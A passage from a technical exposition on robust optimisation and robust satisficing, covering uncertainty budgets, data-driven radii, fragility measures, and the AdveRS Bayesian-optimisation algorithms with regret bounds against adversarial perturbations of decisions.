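A cautious user could respond by assuming a very large uncertainty set. *The Price of Robustness* (2004), by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, examines how much such caution worsens the solution's objective value. The paper made the budget parameter $\Gamma$ a standard tool. Older methods protected against every uncertain number taking its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim considered that unlikely, so they used $\Gamma$ to let the user limit how many numbers can do so together. A separate number limits the size of each error.

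Suppose someone packs items into a container of capacity $b$. Item $i$ has a nominal weight $w_i$, which may turn out higher by up to $\hat w_i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the item goes in and 0 if it doesn't. The protected constraint is

$$\sum_i w_ix_i+\max_{\substack{0\le z_i\le1\\ \sum_i z_i\le\Gamma}}\ \sum_i\hat w_iz_ix_i\ \le\ b.$$

The second term is a safety margin, the spare capacity needed if the adversary uses its budget on the packed items whose weights can rise most.

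One of their examples has 200 items with weights between 20 and 29, each uncertain by 10%, and a container with a capacity of 4,000. Without protection, the best selection has a total value of 5,592. Full protection ($\Gamma=200$) lowers this to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. At $\Gamma=36.8$, the loss is 1.54%, less than a third of the loss under full protection, and the probability that the container is overweight is at most 0.57%.

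But the figure of 0.57% depends on the weights varying independently and being as likely to be too low as too high, so that most of the errors cancel. An adversary has no reason to let them cancel. The margin at $\Gamma=36.8$ is at most about 107 units, which leaves room for a nominal load of roughly 3,900. If the adversary can raise every weight by 10%, that load grows to about 4,280, which is 7% over capacity. The only remaining guarantee then covers increases within $\Gamma$, and it is useful only if $\Gamma$ really limits what the adversary can do.

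### Can data supply the radius?

A user with records of past disturbances might hope to calculate $r$ from them. Much of the research on this concerns distributional uncertainty sets, from which the adversary chooses a probability distribution for the uncertain quantities instead of a single perturbation. The set contains every distribution within $r$ of the recorded one. A common measure of distance is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

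A concentration bound limits the probability that the recorded distribution is far from the true one. Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, quote the standard result for $n$ independent records of $m$ quantities. If extreme values are rare enough, and $r\le1$,

$$\Pr\bigl[W(P,\hat P_n)>r\bigr]\le c_1\exp\bigl(-c_2\,n\,r^{\max(m,2)}\bigr),$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, $P$ the true distribution, $\hat P_n$ the recorded one, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability $\xi$ gives

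$$r=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\xi)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)}.$$

Halving this radius takes four times as many records with two uncertain quantities and 1,024 times as many with ten. Long and colleagues add that the constants are hard to estimate and the bound is probably loose, so practitioners seldom use it to set $r$. Kurtz and van Parys describe a worse case in machine learning, where a predictor is usually accurate but the only provable error bound is far larger than its typical error. An uncertainty set built from that bound is too large to be useful.

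The usual substitute is cross-validation, which tries different radii on records set aside for testing. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) splits the records into $k$ parts, selects a radius in each of $k$ holdout runs and averages the $k$ radii. Long and colleagues point out that this is difficult with few records, and a firm that plans week by week collects at most 52 a year.

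Cross-validation also looks for a radius that performs well, and the resulting set need not contain the truth. In simulations by Kurtz and van Parys, a buyer chooses amounts of 50 items to meet a requirement as cheaply as possible when prices are uncertain. They drew 5,000 price records, used 80% of them to build uncertainty sets of various sizes around the average prices, and tested the resulting purchases on the rest. The best balance between average and worst cost came from sets with at most about 12% of the radius needed to cover 99% of the training records. Above about 17%, enlarging the set raised both costs.

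The sets that performed well contained no training or test records. With 50 prices varying at once, hardly any record is close to the average in all of them. On the squared scale that Kurtz and van Parys use, a typical record is at a distance of about 50, while the well-performing sets extend only to about 9. The radius was useful because it made the buyer spread purchases over more items, but the formal guarantee did not apply to any of the prices the buyer actually faced.

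Conformal prediction is a newer way to choose a radius with a stated probability of coverage. If $r$ is the 90th smallest of 99 past perturbation sizes, the next perturbation is no larger than $r$ with probability at least 90%. This guarantee requires the past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely. *Conformal-DRO* (2026) builds distributional sets on this assumption, and *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) extends conformal calibration to robust satisficing. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) also fits the shape of the set to the decision, then recalibrates the set on separate data, because using the same records to choose the shape and check the coverage would bias the result.

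A conformal radius for single outcomes is not automatically valid for distributions. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) recommends it only as a starting point, because it controls one quantile of the outcomes and does not ensure that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses one model to predict the set's centre and another to predict its radius, but the guarantee still requires the set to contain the true distribution with a known probability.

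Fairbrother and colleagues build budgeted sets without using probabilities. Their simplest construction starts from a list of observed cost scenarios. Each item's lowest observed cost becomes its lower limit, the difference between its highest and lowest observed costs becomes its maximum increase, and $\Gamma$ is the smallest value for which the set includes every scenario on the list. This takes little computation, and they prove that the solution's worst cost over the list is at most $N$ times the best attainable, where $N$ is the number of scenarios. In 500 simulated data sets, the solutions were nearly optimal, far better than that bound.

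They also tested the construction on travel times for 1,318 road segments in Chicago, with up to 1,000 scenarios. The results are good evidence that a budgeted set can replace a long list of scenarios, which makes the optimisation much easier to solve. But in all these tests they scored the solutions on the same scenarios they had used to build the sets, so the results do not show how the solutions would perform on a day with new traffic.

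### An adversary who departs from the record

Suppose a user of the running example has recorded 99 perturbations, none larger than 0.3, but the adversary's true budget is 1. The conformal radius is then at most 0.3, so the user chooses A. Cross-validation also favours A, because A returns at least 7 on every record and B never returns more than 7. The adversary then makes a perturbation of size 1, and A returns 0. The adversary could have caused this deliberately by keeping its perturbations small while the user collected the data.

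The concentration bound fails for the same reason, because it assumes that the records are independent draws from the distribution that will also generate future data. More such data makes the problem worse, since $r$ shrinks as $n$ grows and the user becomes more confident in a set that leaves out the attack. The theorem of Fairbrother and colleagues still holds, because it assumes nothing about how the scenarios arose, but it covers only the listed scenarios and their mixtures.

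A coverage guarantee can allow for some departure from the past. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if the new distribution is within $\rho$ of the old one in total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any event), coverage falls by at most $\rho$. With $\rho=0.2$, a 90% guarantee becomes a 70% guarantee. If the adversary always does something that never happened before, $\rho$ is 1 and no guarantee is left. The user also has to know $\rho$, which is itself a budget for how far the distribution can shift.

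If the budget varies, even an accurate history of it may not determine a single right radius. Suppose the budget is 0.2 in nine rounds out of ten and 3 in the other, and the adversary always makes the worst perturbation the budget allows. Design A then averages 7.2 but returns 0 when the budget is 3, while Design C averages 3.76 but never returns less than 2.5. With the same history, a user who cares about the total return should assume a small radius, and one who cannot survive a return of 0 should assume a large one.

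It is safer to base $r$ on what the adversary is physically able to do than on what it has done in the past. A physical limit, if it is real, still holds when the adversary changes its behaviour or the budget varies. However, such limits are often far above the usual perturbation. If the mechanism in this last example can never shift a decision by more than 3, the user can safely assume $r=3$, but robust optimisation then selects C and gives up about half of the available result in nine rounds out of ten.

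## How can a robust choice be defined without a budget?

A user who cannot justify a particular perturbation radius may still know what result is good enough. Robust satisficing takes that result as a target $\tau$ and selects the decision that best maintains it as the perturbation grows.

### Simon's rule and the set it still needs

The idea of choosing by a target goes back to Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He objected to theories in which people rank every possible outcome and compute the best choice, because he saw no evidence that anyone does this in complicated situations. He instead divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. In his example, someone selling a house regards \$15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of \$16,000 and \$25,000 are then both satisfactory, although the second is plainly better. The seller often can't compare them, because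 offers often arrive one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, call Simon's paper the first formal model of choice by someone with limited powers of calculation.

For choices with uncertain outcomes, Simon proposed looking for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and he compared this rule with the max-min rule. If perturbations can have any size up to $r$, an option passes his test when $V_r(x)\ge\tau$. The test greatly reduces the amount of searching. In two chess positions that Simon tried, searching for a clearly winning move required examining fewer than 100 of about $10^{24}$ legal lines of play.

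The test still requires a list of possible outcomes, and it may pass several options or none. In the running example with $\tau=3.5$, designs A, B and C all pass at $r=0.5$, with worst-case values of 5, 6 and 3.75, but none passes at $r=2$. Simon proposed raising the target when satisfactory options are easy to find and lowering it when they are scarce. Robust satisficing instead keeps the target fixed and varies $r$. As $r$ grows from 0, B is the last of the three designs to fail.

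Simon had also noticed that people want this kind of protection. He gave students and friends a problem whose payoff depended heavily on an event with no computable probability. They disliked the options that led to either a large profit or ruin, and tried to invent others that were less sensitive to the event.

### Holding to a target over the largest possible set

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, turned this preference into a general rule for rational choice. A decision maker should decide what outcome would be good enough, then choose the option that achieves it under the widest range of conditions. A student choosing a college, for example, would ask how wrong their estimates of each college could be before it stopped being satisfactory. Simon had argued from the limits of human calculation, but Schwartz and his co-authors argue from the limits of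 the available information. Even someone who could calculate perfectly cannot maximise an expected value without knowing the probabilities. Their formal version of the rule is called info-gap decision theory.

Operations researchers reached a similar rule by dropping probabilities from an older model. In 1963, Abraham Charnes and William Cooper proposed choosing the decision with the highest probability of meeting all requirements, which requires being able to calculate that probability. *Satisficing Models under Uncertainty*, by Jaillet, Jena and colleagues, describes a version that doesn't need probabilities. The user supplies a cost limit and a family of uncertainty sets that grow with a single number $\alpha$. The model finds the decision that stays within the cost limit and meets every other requirement over the largest possible set in that family.

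This takes little more computation than robust optimisation. A computer tries one value of $\alpha$ and solves an ordinary robust problem for the corresponding set. If it finds a solution, it tries a larger value; otherwise, it tries a smaller one.

### Limiting the rate of loss

A decision chosen this way meets its requirements everywhere inside the largest set, but the model puts no limit on how badly it may do outside. The robust satisficing model of Long and colleagues replaces that sharp edge with a rate. The result $f(x,\theta)$ depends on an uncertain quantity $\theta$, and the user has a recorded distribution $\hat P_n$ of its past values. In the form that Sim, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, give for results that should be large, the model is

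$$\kappa_\tau=\min_{x\in X,\;k\ge0} k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tau-\mathbb E_P[f(x,\theta)]\ \le\ k\,W(P,\hat P_n)\ \text{ for every distribution } P,$$

where $W$ is again the Wasserstein distance and $\mathbb E_P$ is the average under $P$.

When $P$ is the recorded distribution, the distance is 0, so the constraint requires the decision to reach the target on average over the records. For any other $P$, the average may fall short of the target by at most $k$ per unit of distance. The model minimises $k$. If $k=2$ and the true distribution is at a distance of 0.1 from the recorded one, the average result is at most 0.2 below the target.

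The model doesn't include a radius, but for every $r$, its solution guarantees a shortfall of at most $\kappa_\tau r$ if the true distribution is within $r$ of the recorded one. Long and colleagues use this to show that the probability of a shortfall above $\kappa_\tau r$ is no greater than the probability that the true distribution is more than $r$ from the recorded one. A user can therefore apply a concentration bound after choosing the decision, so a poor estimate of the bound's constants doesn't affect the choice.

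Robust satisficing, the model of Long and colleagues, accepts some shortfall inside the uncertainty set in exchange for a limit on the shortfall outside it, where robust optimisation guarantees nothing. They stress that their model is not a relaxed form of robust optimisation.

In one of their examples, a firm stocks several locations before it knows the demand at each. A unit costs 1 if ordered in advance and 2 if delivered in an emergency. Suppose there are ten locations, each with a demand of at most 10 units. If the firm assumes that total demand is at most 40, the robust solution is to order nothing in advance, because the worst-case demand always appears where the firm has least stock.

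Now suppose the firm has a cost target of 50 and measures distance from a reference demand of zero. Ordering 5 units for every location gives a fragility of 1, compared with 1.5 for ordering nothing.

| Demand | Cost if the firm orders nothing | Cost if it orders 5 units per location |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 |
| 10 units at four locations | 80 | 90 |
| 10 units at all ten locations | 200 | 150 |

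The stock costs the firm 10 more at the edge of the assumed set and saves it 50 when demand is at its maximum. If there is no demand, all of the stock is wasted. The firm risks this by accepting a target of 50 when a cost of 0 was possible.

### What the fragility measure requires

Long and colleagues also ask what principles a person must accept to rank decisions by $k$. Let $v=\tau-f(x,\theta)$ be a decision's shortfall, which is negative when the result exceeds the target. The fragility measure $\rho(v)$ is the smallest $k\ge0$ such that, under every distribution $P$, the average of $v$ is at most $k$ times the distance of $P$ from the reference. They prove that the measure has five properties.

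- Monotonicity: if one decision's shortfall is always at least as large as another's, its fragility is at least as large too.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every shortfall by a positive number multiplies the fragility by the same number. Counting in pence instead of pounds makes every decision 100 times as fragile and leaves their order unchanged.
- Subadditivity: the fragility of two shortfalls added together is at most the sum of their separate fragilities, so pooling two risks under a single combined target never increases the total.
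- Pro-robustness: a decision that can never miss the target has a fragility of 0.
- Anti-fragility: a decision that misses the target on average under the reference distribution has infinite fragility.

The last two properties express the satisficing attitude. A decision that always beats the target by 1 and a decision that always beats it by 100 both have a fragility of 0, so the extra 99 makes no difference to the measure. The standard risk measures in finance cannot have this property, because under them a guaranteed gain of 1 must reduce the risk by exactly 1. Positive homogeneity and subadditivity together make the measure convex, which makes it easier to minimise by computer.

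Long and colleagues also show the converse, that any measure with these properties (and a technical continuity condition) is a fragility measure. Under further conditions, one can work out which distance between distributions the measure implies. The axioms do not determine which distance is right, so the user still has to choose it, as in robust optimisation.

Fragility belongs to a broader class of measures that *Satisficing measures for analysis of risky positions* (2007) introduced for investments, because investors often find it more natural to state a target than a tolerance for risk. Sim and colleagues cite a survey in which over 90% of 74 executive MBA students said their companies set a profit target in every accounting period.

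### Three definitions for a perturbed decision

Saday and colleagues apply these ideas to an adversary who moves the decision itself. They replace the recorded distribution with the unperturbed decision, and the Wasserstein distance with $d(x,x+\delta)$. The change is smaller than it looks, because Long and colleagues had already pointed out that their model has a version without probabilities. That version has a single reference value $\hat\theta$, and its constraint is a condition on individual outcomes, so the result at $\theta$ may fall short of the target by at most $k$ times the distance between $\theta$ and $\hat\theta$.

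The definitions below assume that $f$ is known. Saday and colleagues also build learning algorithms on them for the case where it is not.

RS-1 uses fragility. For each decision, it finds the smallest rate of loss that covers every perturbation, however large:

$$\kappa_\tau(x)=\min\bigl\{k\ge0:\ f(x+\delta)\ge\tau-k\,d(x,x+\delta)\ \text{ for every }\delta\in\Delta_\infty(x)\bigr\}.$$

The set $\Delta_\infty(x)$ contains every perturbation that leads to another decision in $X$. If $f(x)\ge\tau$, the fragility of $x$ is the largest shortfall per unit of distance that any perturbation can cause, or 0 if none causes a shortfall. If $f(x)<\tau$, the fragility is infinite. RS-1 chooses the decision with the lowest fragility.

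RS-2 uses the critical radius, the largest perturbation size at which a decision is still sure to reach the target:

$$\varepsilon_\tau(x)=\max\{r\ge0:\ V_r(x)\ge\tau\}.$$

RS-2 chooses the decision with the largest critical radius, so it is a version of the largest-set model with a ball of perturbations around each decision. A decision that misses the target without any perturbation has no critical radius, and Saday and colleagues assign it the value $-\infty$.

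RS-G is a general form with an adjustable power $p\ge1$:

$$\kappa_{\tau,p}(x)=\min\bigl\{k\ge0:\ f(x+\delta)\ge\tau-[k\,d(x,x+\delta)]^p\ \text{ for every }\delta\in\Delta_\infty(x)\bigr\}.$$

It chooses the decision with the lowest $\kappa_{\tau,p}(x)$. All three definitions need a target that some unperturbed decision can reach. In the running example, none of them can select a design for a target of 11, because the highest summit is 10.

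### From a steady decline to a sharp edge

With $p=1$ the power has no effect, and the definition of RS-G is the same as that of RS-1. The other extreme takes one more step. For a decision that reaches the target when unperturbed, and that some perturbation can push below it, solving the constraint for $k$ gives

$$\kappa_{\tau,p}(x)=\max_{\delta:\,f(x+\delta)<\tau}\ \frac{\bigl(\tau-f(x+\delta)\bigr)^{1/p}}{d(x,x+\delta)}.$$

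As $p$ grows, the numerator approaches 1 for every positive shortfall. A shortfall of 3.5 gives a numerator of 1.13 at $p=10$ and 1.01 at $p=100$, while a shortfall of 0.01 gives 0.63 and then 0.95. In the limit, only the distance in the denominator matters, so the largest ratio comes from the nearest perturbation that causes a miss. The distance to that perturbation is the critical radius $\varepsilon_\tau(x)$, so $\kappa_{\tau,p}(x)$ tends to $1/\varepsilon_\tau(x)$. The decision that minimises this limit has the largest critical radius, which is also the choice of RS-2.

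The shape of the guarantee depends on the power $p$. At $p=1$, the guarantee falls linearly from $\tau$ as the perturbation grows. When $p$ is large, $[k\,d]^p$ is close to 0 for distances below $1/k$ and very large for distances above it, so the guarantee stays near $\tau$ up to that distance and then drops sharply.

Between the extremes, a higher power $p$ gives more protection against small perturbations and less against large ones. For design C with a target of 3.5, the guarantee at $p=1$ is 3.06 against a perturbation of size 1 and 1.75 against one of size 4. At $p=2$, these become 3.38 and 1.5. Saday and colleagues suggest a higher power when large perturbations are unlikely, so the user still needs to know something about the likely sizes.

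### The three hills with two targets

With a target of 5, B's result of $7-2|\delta|$ meets the target up to $|\delta|=1$, its critical radius. Beyond that radius, the shortfall per unit of distance rises until the perturbation reaches flat ground at 3.5, where the shortfall is 5 and the rate is $5/3.5\approx1.43$. Farther out, the shortfall stays at 5 while the distance grows, so the rate falls. The fragility of any of the three designs that reaches the target is therefore the target divided by the distance from its summit to flat ground. That distance is 1 for A, 3.5 for B and 8 for C.

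| Target | Measure | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Critical radius | 0.5 | 1 | Misses the target | B (RS-2) |
| 5 | Fragility | 5 | 1.43 | Infinite | B (RS-1) |
| 3.5 | Critical radius | 0.65 | 1.75 | 1 | B (RS-2) |
| 3.5 | Fragility | 3.5 | 1 | 0.44 | C (RS-1) |

Both rules select B for a target of 5. When the target drops to 3.5, C becomes eligible and the rules select different designs. If the adversary's budget is 1.5, B still guarantees 4, while C guarantees only 3.25 and misses the target. If the budget is 3.5, B can fall to 0, while C still guarantees 2.25. RS-2 selects B because it reaches the target over the wider range of budgets, regardless of how far it falls short beyond that range. RS-1 selects C, which misses the target slightly at moderate budgets but avoids B's large shortfall at higher ones.

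Which attitude makes sense depends on whether a larger shortfall does more harm. If a beam must carry a load of 3.5, one that carries only 3.25 fails just as one that carries 0 does, so RS-2 is the natural rule. If the result is income and 3.5 covers the bills, a shortfall of 0.25 is much easier to manage than one of 3.5, which favours RS-1.

On these three hills, RS-1 always picks the widest one that reaches the target, while RS-2 may pick a narrower one if its summit is high enough. With a target of 6.5, RS-2 chooses A because its high summit gives it a critical radius of 0.35, compared with 0.25 for B. RS-1 chooses B because its fragility is 1.86, compared with 6.5 for A.

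Jaillet and colleagues state a principle that separates the two attitudes. A decision that meets the requirements whenever another does should rank at least as high. Leaving aside perturbations large enough to reach another hill, B meets the target of 3.5 under every perturbation for which C does, and under some for which C does not. RS-2 satisfies the principle, while RS-1 violates it by choosing C. Whether this counts against RS-1 depends on whether the size of a shortfall matters, because the principle is based only on whether decisions meet the requirements, not on how far they fall short.

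With a target of 3.5, RS-G chooses C at every power below about 3.5 and B at every power above that. This threshold depends on the shape of the hills, so a user could not have found it without knowing $f$.

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, question the satisficing half of the idea, pointing out that wanting a robust decision does not by itself commit anyone to settling for a good enough option. They suggest defending satisficing by analogy with approval voting, in which each voter approves any number of candidates and the candidate with the most approvals wins. If each possible circumstance counts as a voter that approves every satisfactory option, the winner is the option that is satisfactory in the most circumstances. This supports the attitude behind RS-2 better than that behind RS-1, because an approval does not record the size of a shortfall. The match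 with RS-2 is still loose, because the smallest perturbation that causes a miss determines the critical radius, regardless of how many larger ones would be harmless.

RS-1 considers every perturbation, so a single very bad point can decide its choice even if it is far away. RS-2 avoids this weakness. Suppose the flat ground had a narrow pit at $x=130$, where the result is $-996.5$. With a target of 3.5, a perturbation into the pit would cause a shortfall of 1,000. The fragilities of A, B and C would become 7.7, 8.3 and 10, so RS-1 would prefer A, the narrowest hill, because it is farthest from the pit. The critical radii would not change. The user could reasonably leave the pit out of the calculation if they knew that no perturbation could exceed 10, but that limit would be a budget.

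## What can be guaranteed when the adversary's budget is unknown?

RS-1 and RS-2 define a robust choice for a known function. Saday and colleagues turn these definitions into algorithms for an unknown function, AdveRS-1 and AdveRS-2 (for "adversarially robust satisficing"). The user supplies a target $\tau$, a distance $d$, a kernel and an upper bound $S$ on the kernel norm of $f$, but not the adversary's budget. In each round $t$ of the search, the adversary perturbs the decision within a budget $\varepsilon_t$.

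### One round against a real adversary

Each round $t$ has five steps.

1. Compute the upper confidence bound $\mathrm{ucb}_{t-1}(x)$ for every decision.
2. Score every decision as if $f$ were equal to that upper bound. AdveRS-1 computes an optimistic fragility $\bar\kappa_t(x)$, and AdveRS-2 computes an optimistic critical radius $\bar\varepsilon_t(x)$.
3. Play the decision $\tilde x_t$ with the lowest optimistic fragility (AdveRS-1) or the largest optimistic critical radius (AdveRS-2).
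4. The adversary picks a perturbation $\delta_t$ of size at most $\varepsilon_t$. The learner observes the perturbed point $x_t=\tilde x_t+\delta_t$ and a noisy value of $f(x_t)$.
5. Add this pair to the data and update the Gaussian process.

The two scores are

$$\bar\kappa_t(x)=\max_{\delta\neq0}\frac{\tau-\mathrm{ucb}_{t-1}(x+\delta)}{d(x,x+\delta)},\qquad \bar\varepsilon_t(x)=\max\{r\ge0:\ \mathrm{ucb}_{t-1}(x+\delta)\ge\tau\ \text{for every }\delta\in\Delta_r(x)\}.$$

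A negative fragility counts as 0 here, and a decision whose own upper bound misses the target is ruled out, as in RS-1 and RS-2. As long as $f$ lies below its upper bound, the true fragility is at least $\bar\kappa_t(x)$ and the true critical radius is at most $\bar\varepsilon_t(x)$.

The three hills show how the algorithms differ. The target is 3.5, and the adversary can either leave a decision alone or push it right by 1.5 or 3.5 units. The table gives possible upper bounds after a few samples.

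| Design | Summit | 1.5 units away | 3.5 units away | Optimistic fragility | Optimistic critical radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.4 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| B | 7.4 | 6 | 2 | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| C | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.20 | 0 |

Both algorithms play A first, because it might meet the target under every perturbation. If the adversary has a budget of 1.5, it moves A to a point in a flat region, where the learner gets about 0. The upper bound at that point drops to about 0.4, which raises A's optimistic fragility to 2.07 and reduces its optimistic radius to 0.

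From this point the algorithms choose differently. AdveRS-1 plays C, which returns 3.25 after a push of 1.5, and stays with C. AdveRS-2 plays B, which returns 4, and stays with B. If the budget later rises to 3.5, C returns 2.25 and B returns 0. Neither algorithm was ever given the budget, and neither had to simulate attacks, because the adversary supplied them.

### Two ways to count the losses

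Write $(a)^+$ for $a$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Lenient regret adds up the shortfalls below the target:

$$R^{\mathrm l}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\tau-f(x_t)\bigr)^+.$$

Robust satisficing regret first subtracts the loss that the least fragile decision could itself suffer. With $\kappa_\tau=\min_x\kappa_\tau(x)$, the lowest true fragility, it is

$$R^{\mathrm{rs}}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\tau-\kappa_\tau\varepsilon_t-f(x_t)\bigr)^+.$$

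*Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2023) introduced this second measure for shifts in the distribution of a context. It cannot exceed lenient regret, because it compares the same results with a lower benchmark. The budget appears in the formula, but only to score the learner afterwards.

In the example above, C has the lowest true fragility, $1.25/3.5\approx0.36$, so the benchmark at a budget of 1.5 is about 2.96. Design C returns 3.25, which is above the benchmark, so AdveRS-1 has no robust satisficing regret in those rounds, although its lenient regret grows by 0.25 in each one. At a budget of 3.5, the benchmark falls to 2.25, which is exactly what C returns, while B returns 2.25 less.

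The lower benchmark can be very easy to meet. In the full three-hill problem with a target of 5, the lowest fragility is $5/3.5$, so at a budget of 3.5 the benchmark is 0. This is the lowest value $f$ can take, so no action can add to this regret. A small robust satisficing regret is informative only while $\kappa_\tau\varepsilon_t$ is small compared with the distance from the target to the worst possible result.

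### The guarantee for AdveRS-1

The width of the confidence bounds again depends on $S$, on the noise and on the probability of failure $\xi$ that the user accepts. With the model's noise variance $\lambda$ set to 1,

$$\beta_t=S+\sigma_0\sqrt{\log\det(\mathbf I+\mathbf K_{t-1})+2\log(1/\xi)},$$

where $\sigma_0$ limits the size of the noise and $\mathbf K_{t-1}$ is the kernel matrix of the points sampled so far. Saday and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\xi$, AdveRS-1 satisfies

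$$R^{\mathrm{rs}}_T\le 4\beta_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T},\qquad R^{\mathrm l}_T\le 4\beta_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T}+S\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\gamma_T$ is the maximum information gain. The theorem requires that some unperturbed decision reaches the target, and it uses a particular distance derived from the kernel. It makes no assumption about the adversary's strategy. The adversary may know $f$ and react to everything the learner does.

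Both bounds follow from one chain of inequalities. If $f$ lies between its confidence bounds, then

$$\begin{aligned}
f(x_t)&\ge \mathrm{ucb}_{t-1}(x_t)-2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)\\
&\ge \tau-\bar\kappa_t(\tilde x_t)\,d(\tilde x_t,x_t)-2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)\\
&\ge \tau-\kappa_\tau\varepsilon_t-2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the confidence interval at $x_t$ is $2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$ wide. The second applies the definition of optimistic fragility to the perturbation the adversary made. The third holds because AdveRS-1 played the decision with the lowest optimistic fragility, which cannot exceed the lowest true fragility, and because the perturbation was no larger than the budget.

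As in StableOpt's proof, the loss in each round is thus at most the width of the confidence interval at the sampled point. The first bound then follows from the same kind of limit on the total uncertainty, here $\sum_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)\le\sqrt{4T\gamma_T}$.

Lenient regret makes no allowance for the term $\kappa_\tau\varepsilon_t$, so the bound must include it. Since $f$ changes by at most $S$ per unit of the kernel's distance, a decision that reaches the target loses at most $S$ per unit of perturbation. Hence $\kappa_\tau\le S$, which gives the second bound. The same argument gives a slightly stronger bound, with $\kappa_\tau$ in place of $S$ and the actual perturbations in place of the budgets, so an adversary with a large budget adds little to the bound if it rarely uses much of that budget.

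The extra term is also small if the budgets shrink. For example, if $\varepsilon_t=1/\sqrt t$, the budgets add up to about 199 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.02 per round. But if the budget stays at 0.5, the term grows in proportion to $T$, and the average loss per round need not fall towards zero.

These bounds describe how losses grow but are far too loose to predict their size. With $S=1$, $\sigma_0=0.1$, $\xi=0.05$ and, for illustration, $\gamma_T=20$ after 1,000 rounds, the first bound allows an average loss of about 0.95 per round, for a function whose values all lie between $-1$ and 1. If $\gamma_T$ grows as the square of $\log T$, the known rate for a squared exponential kernel with one variable, the bound still allows an average loss of about 0.2 per round after 100,000 rounds.

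For rougher functions, the bound on total loss can grow too fast to guarantee that the average loss will shrink. With a Matérn kernel at $\nu=5/2$, the bound that Saday and colleagues give grows roughly as $T^{0.79}$ for two variables, but at least as fast as $T$ for five or more. StableOpt's original bound also fails to give this guarantee for five or more variables.

### A stronger guarantee under a condition

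AdveRS-2 has the same bound without the extra term,

$$R^{\mathrm{rs}}_T\le R^{\mathrm l}_T\le 4\beta_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T},$$

provided that no budget ever exceeds $\varepsilon_\tau=\max_x\varepsilon_\tau(x)$, the largest critical radius of any decision. Put another way, somebody who knew $f$ and the budget would have to be able to guarantee the target in every round.

The proof is even shorter than the one for AdveRS-1. The optimistic critical radius of $\tilde x_t$ is at least $\varepsilon_\tau$, which by the condition is at least $\varepsilon_t$. So whatever the adversary does, the upper bound at the perturbed point still reaches the target, that is, $\mathrm{ucb}_{t-1}(x_t)\ge\tau$. The shortfall is therefore again at most $2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$, and the same sum completes the proof.

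With all three hills and a target of 3.5, the largest critical radius is B's 1.75. For budgets up to 1.75, AdveRS-2 is therefore guaranteed an average loss that falls towards zero. AdveRS-1 has no such guarantee at these budgets. As the example showed, it can settle on C because C is the better choice against pushes that this adversary never makes, even though C misses the target slightly in every round.

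Saday and colleagues point out that without the condition, no algorithm can keep lenient regret growing more slowly than $T$. This is true if the budget exceeds $\varepsilon_\tau$ by a fixed margin in a fixed share of the rounds. A few violations add much less regret, because the proof treats each round separately. Each round that breaks the condition adds at most the gap between the target and the lowest value of $f$ to the regret, and the bound still holds for the remaining rounds.

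A user cannot check the condition in advance because it compares two unknown numbers, but the data can help with one of them. Replacing the upper bound with the lower bound in the formula for the critical radius gives a pessimistic radius, within which a decision is guaranteed, with high probability, to reach the target. The user can then ask whether the adversary could plausibly exceed that radius, which may be easier than naming the adversary's budget without any reference point.

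Saday and colleagues extend the first result to the intermediate rule RS-G. If the algorithm minimises an optimistic version of $\kappa_{\tau,p}(x)$, the shortfalls below $\tau-[\kappa_{\tau,p}\,\varepsilon_t]^p$ also sum to at most $4\beta_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, where $\kappa_{\tau,p}$ is the lowest value of $\kappa_{\tau,p}(x)$ over all decisions.

### A loss that no learner can avoid

A simple function shows that the term growing with the budgets is not a weakness of the proof. Let the decisions be the numbers from 0 to 1, with $f(x)=x$ and a target of 1. With the linear kernel $k(x,x')=xx'$, the kernel's distance is the ordinary distance $|x-x'|$, and $S=1$.

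Suppose the budget in some round is $\varepsilon_t<1$. The adversary pushes every decision downwards as far as it can. The best decision is $x=1$, which leaves the learner with $1-\varepsilon_t$, and every other decision leaves less. The lenient regret of the round is therefore at least $\varepsilon_t$, and over all rounds

$$R^{\mathrm l}_T\ \ge\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t.$$

With a budget of 0.1 in each of 1,000 rounds, the total is at least 100. This matches the extra term in AdveRS-1's bound exactly, because $S=1$.

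A learner who knew $f$ and every budget would lose just as much, and a robust optimiser given the right radius would also play $x=1$. The loss comes from setting the target at the maximum of $f$, which leaves no decision any margin. Robust satisficing regret, which compares the learner with $1-\varepsilon_t$, is 0 for any learner who plays $x=1$.

If the target drops to 0.8, the decision $x=1$ has a critical radius of 0.2, and budgets of 0.1 no longer cause any loss. AdveRS-1's bound still contains a term that grows by 0.1 per round, so the bound is pessimistic in this case. The example proves that no bound can omit the term for every target and function, but it gives little indication of how often an algorithm will incur that loss.

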